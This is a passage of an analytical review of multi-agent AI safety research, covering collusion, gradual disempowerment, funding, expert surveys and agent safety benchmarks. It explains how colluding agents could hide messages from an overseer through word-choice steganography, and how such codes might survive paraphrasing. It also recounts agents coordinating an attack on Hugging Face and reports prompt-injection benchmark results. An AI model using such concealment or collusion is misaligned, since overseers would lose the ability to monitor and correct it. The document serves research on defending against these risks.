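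Hammond and colleagues point to an existing legal rule, joint and several liability. If the agents of four firms together cause damage, the victim can collect full compensation from one firm without working out which agent did what. That firm must then recover the others' shares. But a court would first have to hold each firm responsible for its own agent, and there is little case law on what developers and users should expect agents to do.

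Governments could also look for arrangements that work only because people are slow. An AI assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes and let its user cancel all but one later. If many people had such an assistant, restaurants would probably have to charge deposits. The same search could reveal more serious weaknesses in banking, where assistants that constantly move savings to the best rate might drain a bank's deposits.

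Hammond and colleagues say new tests are needed to learn how likely and severe these risks are. The seven factors therefore don't give funders an order of priority.

### Attacks that depend on interaction

Christian Schroeder de Witt, who contributed to the Hammond report, has led an effort to make multi-agent security its own field. Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, describe security in multi-agent systems as "non-compositional", meaning that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system.

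This can happen with permissions. Suppose the company that uses AI to buy supplies tells one supplier's agent which parts it needs, another's when it needs them, and a third's how many. Each answer is harmless on its own, and each supplier needs it to make an offer. But if the three agents share what they were told, they can work out the company's production plan and sell it to a competitor.

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also make the stronger claim that an overseer may be unable to detect harmful coordination even if it can read every message. In their opening illustration, two malicious agents share a message board with a human user and plan how to deceive the user through posts that look innocent.

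The agents can do this with steganography, which hides one message inside another. Suppose two agents share a secret key, and one writes a post with ten places where either of two words, such as "quick" and "fast", would be equally natural. The agent encrypts its secret into 1s and 0s that look random. At each of the ten places, it uses the first word for a 1 and the second for a 0. Ten choices can encode any one of 1,024 instructions. The other agent reads off the choices and decrypts them, while an overseer without the key sees only ordinary variation in wording.

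Language models were not yet very good at hiding messages from an overseer in 2024. In an experiment by Motwani and colleagues, which Hammond and colleagues report, GPT-4 sent a hidden message past an equally capable overseer 26% of the time. GPT-3.5 succeeded 18% of the time, and the much older GPT-2 showed no ability to do it. The improvement across models is a better reason for concern than the 26%, because nobody had trained them to hide messages. The models also did better when they shared background knowledge that the overseer lacked, as copies of one model often would.

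An overseer could paraphrase each message before delivering it, as Anthropic recommends for models under supervision. Swapping "quick" and "fast" at random would destroy the code in the example. But Hammond and colleagues note that watermarks, a similar kind of hidden pattern in text, have survived paraphrasing surprisingly well, so agents might find codes that survive it too. Restricting agents to fixed forms with a few allowed values would be safer, but language-model agents are useful largely because they can discuss things nobody anticipated.

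Schroeder de Witt and colleagues say they are trying to anticipate threats not yet widely observed. The Hugging Face incident now allows a partial check. The agents did coordinate through a shared message board, but most of what they wrote was legible, and OpenAI's staff already knew of an earlier board. Better concealment would have made the attack harder to investigate, but the attack didn't depend on it. This suggests that acting on visible coordination deserves at least as much effort as finding hidden codes.

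Their agenda also lists open problems in designing safer environments, tracing where information came from, containing attacks and working out who was responsible. It is very broad, and includes poisoned model updates and phishing attacks on the people who run the model. Defenders need this breadth because attackers look for the easiest way in, but it is less helpful for a research field, since almost any security project could qualify.

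Schroeder de Witt and colleagues have since updated the agenda with research from 2026. One addition is work by Hagag and colleagues on how a group's design, such as who can message whom and whether agents share memory, affects the threats it faces. Other researchers are working on detection. *Colosseum* (2026) is about auditing collusion among agents that are supposed to cooperate, and it builds on literature that includes the Hammond report.

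### Losing influence without a misaligned system

Jan Kulveit, another contributor to the Hammond report, and his colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose their influence over society's most important systems through a long series of small steps. They think this could happen without an openly hostile AI or any single transformative advance, and that it could end in an existential catastrophe.

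Taxes are one example. A government that raises most of its money from taxes on wages needs people to be in work, so it has a practical reason to care about their health and education and to listen when they go on strike. If firms replace most of their workers with AI, the money comes from the firms instead, and much of that reason disappears. This may happen even if every agent does exactly what its owner wants. A firm that kept its human staff for the good of society might lose its customers to a cheaper rival.

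*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar pathway, in which people lose economically viable jobs to AI and can no longer afford basic necessities. It classifies the risk as unintentional and multi-agent. Much of the remedy would involve managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met, rather than changing the technology itself.

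This scenario fits Google DeepMind's definition of a structural risk much better than the Hugging Face incident does. Retraining one model or changing one manager's mind wouldn't prevent it. It also resembles the fourth category of risk that Zvi Mowshowitz wanted OpenAI to add.

A serious objection is that the process might not run to the end. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the scenario and of a related one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people are losing power. This is a strong assumption, because AI companies need electricity, building permits and customers with money, and people who lose their jobs can still vote. They might tax or restrict AI long before they became powerless. But a government would know that its country might fall behind competitors if it did this alone.

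Kulveit and colleagues think the outcome is avoidable, but that preventing it would take international coordination, comprehensive regulation and major changes in society, along with much more research and data. So far, their case is an argument about incentives, and no experiment could test all of it. Researchers could still test parts, for instance by checking whether governments that depend less on taxing their citizens are also less responsive to them.

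### Whether alignment should come first

Hammond and colleagues observe that the vast majority of AI safety research has dealt with one system at a time. There is a good case for studying single systems first, and they concede several points in its favor. Sam Bowman's checklist follows a similar order.

An agent with hidden aims can undermine any rules for groups by lying to the monitor and breaking agreements whenever it isn't being watched. Aligning the model also prevents some group failures directly, as the Hugging Face incident suggests.

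Once agents are aligned, greater ability should make cooperation easier. If they share a goal and can communicate, one can announce a plan and the others can follow it, because none has a reason to lie. If they have different owners, they can search many more deals than people could, check that everyone keeps to what was agreed, and act as mediators. An agent that served one of the ten firms well would look for a deal in which the firms all hold back, since its firm loses 5 without one.

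Agents that run on the same model might not need a deal to cooperate. Each could reason that the others will probably make the same choice it does, so the only realistic outcomes are that all of them cooperate or none do. Some decision theorists defend this reasoning, which Douglas Hofstadter called superrationality.

On this view, alignment research done now is useful both directly and because aligned AI will help solve the remaining coordination problems. Designing markets for agents today might be wasted effort if future agents are very different.

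Hammond and colleagues reply that aligned agents inherit their owners' conflicts. If two firms want the same contract, their loyal agents will compete for it as hard as the firms would. Even if AI could resolve today's human disputes, it might bring more complicated ones of its own, just as adults can stop children from fighting but still fight one another.

The reply is particularly strong where agents have private information. Suppose a seller's agent offers a part that costs the seller 8. The part is worth either 10 or 20 to the buyer, with equal probability, and only the buyer's agent knows which. The buyer will accept any price up to the part's value. At a price of 10, the seller is certain to make 2. At a price of 20, it makes 12 half the time, or 6 on average, so its agent asks for 20. Half the time the part is worth only 10 to the buyer and there is no sale, although a price of 9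 would have left both firms better off.

Both agents have served their owners faithfully, and neither has made a mistake. If the seller's agent were more intelligent, it would still ask for the same price. The buyer's agent can't help by saying that the part is worth only 10, because it would have reason to say that even if the part were worth more to its owner.

Software agents may be able to prove things to each other in ways that people can't, by letting others inspect their code or by using cryptography to prove one fact without revealing the rest. If the buyer's agent could prove that the part was worth only 10, the seller's agent could safely lower its price. A refusal to prove it would suggest that the true value was 20. Hammond and colleagues are hopeful about such methods but say that much of the work is still theoretical. Someone would also have to build the tools and get both sides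 to use them, which alignment alone doesn't achieve. The tools can make threats credible as well as promises.

The argument for putting alignment first seems right about agents with a single owner, because the owner can give them all the same goal and instructions. It is much weaker for agents with different owners. A deal among the ten firms needs a record of who sent each request and a penalty that they all accept. Capable agents could help design both, but a firm that profits from the present arrangement can tell its agent to refuse, and an aligned agent will obey. Some of these problems have also already occurred, as the German petrol stations show.

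Hammond and colleagues accept that agents can do little if their owners' aims are completely opposed. They suggest it may be better not to deploy the agents at all in such cases.

### Public money and fellowships

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds ambitious research, now provides some of the public funding that Hammond and colleagues called for. ARIA says its *Scaling Trust* programme has nearly £50 million to help AI agents coordinate securely on people's behalf. This is about twelve times the first phase of the UK AI Security Institute's systemic safety grants, and almost twice the institute's Alignment Project awards. Britain therefore spends much more public money on interaction between agents than the institute's three small projects suggest.

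ARIA's *Scaling Trust call for proposals* (2026), with a deadline of 24 March, offered grants of £100,000 to £3 million for projects of 3 to 18 months. ARIA planned to choose four to six teams to build open-source tools, such as those for negotiation and verification between agents. Three research centres and another four to twelve teams would do fundamental research, partly so that researchers can prove security rather than only test for it.

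Before that, ARIA had funded a series of short exploratory projects, which ran from December 2025 to February 2026. One project, on formally verified coordination among agents, was close to the problems in the Hammond report. Others were less closely related, such as Martin Kleppmann's work at Cambridge on cryptographically verifiable supply-chain data and Larissa Pschetz's at Edinburgh on "trusted molecular memory". The £50 million therefore covers much more than interaction between AI agents. ARIA has since funded projects from its earlier calls and moved to rolling applications, through which it expects to support only a few more.

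The programme's centrepiece is the Scaling Trust Arena, which ARIA planned to launch in the third quarter of 2026 with a prize pool of several million pounds. In this physical space, agents would run organisations in a small economy, trading, making payments, operating machines and selling real products. The arena could become the kind of shared testing ground that the Gradient Institute has called for. ARIA also wants agents to remain secure when others are hostile, as they may well be on the open internet.

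But the Arena would reveal harm like that in the ten-firm case only if the organisers measured the whole economy's performance as well as each team's.

The Cooperative AI Foundation supports researchers on a much smaller scale. Its *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027* offers students $7,000 a year for conferences and computing, $600 for wellbeing and productivity, small equipment grants, and travel to some events. It doesn't cover tuition or living costs, so it can help students who already have funding but can't pay anyone to enter the field.

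## What research counts, expert surveys and benchmarks show

The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities is better evidence of what the field considers important than one funder's choices, because people from rival companies and countries worked on it together. The first edition came out of a meeting in Singapore in April 2025, and Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) updated it after a second meeting in May 2026. The new edition has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Alibaba, Huawei and the UK's AI Security Institute.

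### What the 2026 edition added

The 2025 edition divided safety research into three areas: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment. Bengio and colleagues added a fourth, societal resilience, because the year's incidents had shown that prevention alone wasn't enough. They also wrote a companion report on managing the risks of agents.

They describe two developments concerning agents since the first meeting. Agents that can control a browser or a whole computer became easy to obtain, and agents began to interact and act together on the web, where people know little about what the agents do.

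The spread of single agents matters because a safe model doesn't guarantee a safe agent. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which agents were often more likely to comply with harmful requests than the same models running as chatbots. They therefore want developers to make the agent's instructions, tools and environment safe too, and evaluators to record all three with each test result. These recommendations apply to a single deployed agent, but the new edition also includes research topics on groups of agents.

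| Research area | Single agents | Interaction between agents |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Record the agent's tools, memory and surroundings with each result | Analyse risks that emerge when several AI systems and people interact |
| Development | Design safe tools and instructions, and confine agents to sandboxes | Teach agents to delegate and cooperate safely, and attack whole groups to find weaknesses |
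| Control | Monitor a running system and intervene, sometimes with a second AI system as overseer | No separate topic |
| Societal resilience | Give agents identities that others can check | Build protocols, reputation systems, contracts and market rules |

The gap under control is awkward because the attack on Hugging Face would belong there. Those agents all ran on one company's computers, and better monitoring of the group could have stopped them. Bengio and colleagues do call for methods to monitor and control many agents at once, but they do so under societal resilience, where they mainly have in mind agents on the open web. The contributors met two months before the attack, so their discussions couldn't draw on it.

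The 2026 edition discusses interaction within teams of agents that serve one user separately from interaction between agents that serve different users. A team has to delegate safely, communicate reliably and keep one member's mistake from spreading. Agents with different users have to cooperate where they can without becoming easy for uncooperative agents to exploit. According to Bengio and colleagues, developers don't yet train language-model agents to deal strategically with competitors or adversaries.

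Much of this material comes from work that has already shaped the debate. Bengio and colleagues rely on Hammond and colleagues for the kinds of failure, on Tomašev and colleagues for markets and delegation, and on Kulveit and colleagues for the gradual loss of human influence. The consensus is good evidence that these ideas have reached a wide and fairly senior audience, but it adds no new evidence that they are right.

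Interaction between agents also ranks lower than the number of topics suggests. It isn't among the three research priorities that the executive summary names as critical after the past year: preventing and withstanding misuse, making openly downloadable models safer, and testing and controlling models that resist oversight. One of the six priorities listed for agents in the economy, red-teaming groups of agents, is mainly about interaction. A separate list on cyber misuse includes monitoring collections of agents for coordinated attacks.

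Including a topic on any of these lists doesn't commit anyone to fund it, and the document's contributors didn't all agree on how to rank the topics. They also doubt that research is the main bottleneck. They write that some prominent incidents of the past year were kinds of incident that researchers had known how to mitigate for years, but market incentives alone weren't enough to prevent them. OpenAI's experience fits this view. Its staff found the agents' message board in June and let the test continue, and more research on groups of agents wouldn't have changed that decision unless someone had acted on it.

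### Ten principles for deployed agents

The companion report is closer to what a company could use on Monday morning. Bengio and colleagues drew on the practices of leading developers, on academic research and on rules from the United States, China, Singapore and the EU, and arrived at ten principles:

- In design, an agent should have only the access it needs, an identity that others can trace, and records that an auditor can check.
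- Before and during deployment, its operator should validate it for the task, make it resilient to attack, and see that it stays stable among other agents.
- In operation, the operator should keep checking its behaviour, be able to interrupt it, make its activity legible, and keep people in charge.

Of the ten principles, only "multi-agent stability" is specifically about interaction between agents. It gets about three pages, as many as any other principle. The contributors say that some of the practices behind the principles already have tools that work across companies, while those for multi-agent systems, and for the supply chains of outside components that agents depend on, are still being researched.

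Companies agree more on identifying agents than on any other part of the infrastructure, but some popular agents still ignore robots.txt, the file that lists which pages of a website automated visitors should avoid. Tools for detecting and remedying harm are less developed, and most monitoring still happens inside individual systems.

Going by their names, the principles cover what an agent can access, what records it leaves, how well it withstands pressure and who can stop it, but none is directly about its goals. An agent could have narrow access, a verified identity and a perfect log, and work exactly as built, while pursuing an aim that harms people. Narrow access would limit the damage, and a person might notice in time, but neither would correct the aim. A company that used only the ten principles as its checklist could overlook agents' goals, which Bengio and colleagues address in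 the main report.

### How 272 experts rated the risk

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) measured how dangerous experts think each problem is, which a list of priorities doesn't show. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then change their own. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 completed all three.

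The experts considered 24 risks, and each rated only those on which they claimed expertise. Multi-agent risks had 109 raters, compared with 84 for weapons and cyberattacks. People judged their own expertise, but the topic is evidently no longer limited to a few specialists. The study's definition of multi-agent risks covers conflict and collusion that arise from agents' incentives, as well as problems that arise from the structure of a group, such as cascading failures, selection pressures, new security weaknesses and a lack of shared information and trust.

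For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the next five years. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy and privacy. Experts did this twice, once assuming that companies and governments carry on as they are, and once assuming that they take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions.

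The five risks experts rated most severe were dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, the centralisation of power, and false information, with average scores between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5. Multi-agent risks were not among them. Even with pragmatic precautions, the experts' average estimates gave all 24 risks a more than 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030, and five of them a more than 10% chance. Multi-agent risks were not among those five, so their average estimate was between 5% and 10%.

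A risk ranked outside the top five here can still be very serious. Saeri and colleagues note that many risk management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable, and a 5% chance would still alarm an aviation regulator.

The ranking is also inexact because different panels of experts rated different risks. Environmental harm, one of the five risks still above 10%, had the smallest panel, with only 34 experts. A separate question avoided this problem by asking every expert to choose up to three of the 24 risks that concerned them most. Multi-agent risks missed the top five there too. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, and the fifth-placed risk had 21.6%.

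Experts could also interpret the measure of harm differently. The flash crash of 2010 briefly wiped out about $1 trillion, ten times the $100 billion that counts as a catastrophe. The scale refers to direct financial loss, so a fall that soon reverses probably shouldn't qualify, but an expert imagining agents in financial markets could easily have counted it. Two experts with the same expectations about future crashes might therefore give very different answers.

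Saeri and colleagues set a strict test for whether experts agreed on who is vulnerable to each risk and who should deal with it. At least 90% of answers had to fall within one point of the median on a five-point scale, and most had to match the median exactly. Experts agreed far more at the extremes. When the median answer was "extremely vulnerable", 81% of cases passed the test, compared with 14% when it was "moderately vulnerable". There was no such test for severity, because experts gave a spread of probabilities instead of one score. They differed most about how likely a catastrophe was.

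Some of the disagreement would remain even with better evidence. Saeri and colleagues illustrate this with the question of whether companies that provide computing power, cloud services and data should be held responsible for multi-agent risks. One expert thought them highly responsible because they carry the traffic between agents and tools and could require authentication for every sensitive request. Someone else could accept the same facts and still think a network provider too remote from the harm to be liable.

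### A risk or a catalyst

One expert in the study questioned whether multi-agent risks belong on the list, calling them "more a catalyst of other risks" than a risk on their own. The expert also thought the remedies would come from other areas of safety work. Transparency and interpretability would deal with agents that invent private languages, and proper controls on deployed systems would deal with agents that coordinate cyberattacks.

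If that is right, a low ranking partly reflects how experts classify catastrophes. Suppose cyberattacks, fraud and disinformation each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that interaction between agents is essential to 3 of those 10 percentage points in each case. Two experts could agree on all of this and still score multi-agent risks differently. An expert who classifies each catastrophe only by its final form would give them zero, while one who counts every catastrophe that needed interaction would give them about 9%. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that some of the risks on their list overlap, although each has a separate label.

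Other comments suggest that this happened to some extent. One expert worried that people could lose their autonomy to millions of interacting agents that society depended on too heavily to switch off. Another, writing about the lack of transparency, imagined 100 or 200 linked agents spread across three continents and asked who could audit them. A third expected misaligned AI to take the form of many narrow systems, each doing moderate damage, rather than one superintelligence. All three comments concern interaction, but the experts raised the last two under other headings.

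The catalyst argument works for cyberattacks but fails for the ten firms. Even if their agents were completely transparent and every owner fully controlled its own agent, the group would still lose 50. Without interaction there would be no harm in that case, so interaction isn't worsening some other danger.

By contrast, the experts put competition between AI developers among the most severe risks, with a 16.6% chance of catastrophe if nothing changes. Saeri and colleagues describe this competition as a collective-action problem, as Anthropic did when it revised its policy, which gives it the same structure as the ten-firm case. Experts may have good reasons to fear the companies more, since a race between them affects every system they build. But they don't seem to doubt that separate parties can each make sensible decisions that together lead to disaster.

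These percentages are expert estimates, not incident rates. The UK's AI Security Institute could report how often agents took unsanctioned actions in its tests because it knew the number of runs. Nobody keeps a comparable count of interactions between agents with different owners, so experts have little to calibrate their estimates against. The experts were also AI risk specialists, some of whom had volunteered, and such people tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than experienced forecasters do. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, but they defined catastrophe far more strictly, as around 800 million deaths. Only nine of the 227 experts who described their employer worked for a leading AI company.

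The survey's last round closed in November 2025, while the wave of agents that Bengio and colleagues describe was still growing, and eight months before agents attacked Hugging Face. Experts might rank multi-agent risks higher in a repeat survey, if only because they would now have a vivid example in mind.

### What safety benchmarks for agents measure

Benchmarks, which are standard tests that can be run on any model, should be less sensitive to the news. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 40 that test how safely agents behave, along with five related tools and datasets. The first two appeared in 2023, and the number grew fastest in 2025. Whatever the quality of these benchmarks, their growth is clear evidence that research attention has spread from models to agents.

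A typical benchmark gives one agent a task and some tools, and records what it does. AgentHarm asks for harmful multi-step jobs, and OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 48–55% of them without a jailbreak. InjecAgent hides hostile instructions in material that the agent reads, and an agent built on GPT-4 followed them 24–47% of the time. In ToolEmu, the user's request is innocent, but the agent can cause harm by carrying it out carelessly, such as by emailing the wrong person. The safest agent tested failed 23.9% of the time. Those models are now old, but the benchmarks show how precisely researchers can measure a single agent's failures.

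Li and colleagues sort the dangers into ten categories. One is multi-agent risks, which they define as risks that emerge from interaction, including those that are absent when each agent works alone. The category contains collusion, cascading failures, information leaks between agents, coordination failures, and harmful behaviour that no agent's designer intended.

The boundaries of the category are blurred, though. Li and colleagues class an attack as prompt injection if one compromised agent plants instructions in a message to another. They also warn that the number of benchmarks that cover a risk often overstates how deeply the benchmarks test it. A benchmark in which two agents exchange a few messages might count as covering multi-agent risks, and so might one that runs a whole market for a month. The number of benchmarks that mention interaction is therefore a poor guide to how well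 anyone can measure it.

Benchmarks for single agents and for groups share two other weaknesses. Most use simplified, closed environments, and Li and colleagues find that the realism of the environment systematically affects how safe an agent appears. Many also score only safety, not whether the agent did its job, so an agent that refused every task could get a perfect score. This second weakness would be particularly misleading for groups, because the ten firms' agents would score perfectly if none of them ever used the shared service.

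The review also describes a danger that would be easy to miss in a short test. When an agent works so long that its text no longer fits in the model's memory, the scaffold summarises the earlier part, and the summary may leave out an instruction such as "confirm before acting". The agent then carries on without the restriction. This can happen without an attacker or any change to the model. OpenAI's long-running model had a similar problem with forgotten instructions.

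Li and colleagues tested whether the benchmarks agree with one another by running 12 models on four of them, which covered direct misuse, hidden instructions, and agents that break rules to reach a target. They compared the resulting rankings using Kendall's *W*, which is 1 if all the rankings are identical and 0 if the models' average positions are all the same. *W* was 0.10. Four random rankings would give an average *W* of 0.25, so the benchmarks agreed slightly less than expected by chance. Random rankings would agree at least this much about 94% of the time.

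This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to buy "the safest model", because the winner of one test may come near the bottom of another. It is weaker evidence that the tests are unreliable, since a model can be very good at refusing to help criminals and still be easily fooled by a hostile web page. Comparing several benchmarks for the same danger would be a better check of reliability. With only four rankings, the study could also have missed a modest amount of real agreement.

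The check didn't include multi-agent risks. A similar ranking for them would be hard to interpret because an agent's score depends on the other agents in its group. A model that cooperates well with copies of itself might do badly among agents that exploit cooperation, so there may be no single safety ranking for different benchmarks to reproduce.

### Did companies neglect multi-agent safety?

In 2024, Delaney and colleagues expected multi-agent safety to become more relevant to companies as customers deployed agents. They also listed it among the areas that might progress slowly without outside help. None of the 80 company papers they counted were about multi-agent safety, though a generous count would put the share at about 5%. Repeating the count would be the obvious way to check these predictions, but nobody appears to have published one for 2025 or 2026.

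The few well-known company papers on the topic since then can't replace it, because they were chosen for being about agents and so can't be used to estimate the share. Even a proper new sample of 80 papers would give only moderate evidence of change if the share appeared to double. If the true share were still 5%, such a sample would contain four papers on the topic on average, but it would contain eight or more about one time in 20 by chance. The catalogue of 40 benchmarks doesn't give the share either, because it includes work from everywhere and doesn't measure what companies publish on other subjects.

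In early 2025, Hammond and colleagues found that hardly anyone had applied methods for teaching cooperation to agents built on language models. In July 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that researchers had yet to transfer such methods to leading AI systems. These are informed judgements, not measurements, and the second group had read the first group's work. Still, the gap looks much the same after 17 months, which suggests that the forecast of slow progress was about right.

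The claim about relevance was also right. Google DeepMind's researchers have proposed markets for agents, and Anthropic has described how aligned agents could fail together. It would therefore be too strong to say that the companies neglected multi-agent deployment, though the formal safety policies of Anthropic and OpenAI still give it little attention.

It is harder to say whether outside help changed the outcome, because the forecast described what would happen without it, and the help, including ARIA's large programme, has only started to arrive. The forecast would be compatible with rapid progress over the next two years, or with continued delay if the money is too little or too late.

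Delaney and colleagues also found no company papers on control. By 2026, however, Google DeepMind had published a roadmap for controlling its internal agents, and OpenAI was running monitors that could pause a model in the middle of its work. Research on interaction between different owners' agents has so far produced mostly proposals. This difference fits Delaney and colleagues' argument about blame, since companies face the blame themselves in control, the area that moved into daily practice, but two research areas are too few to prove the argument.
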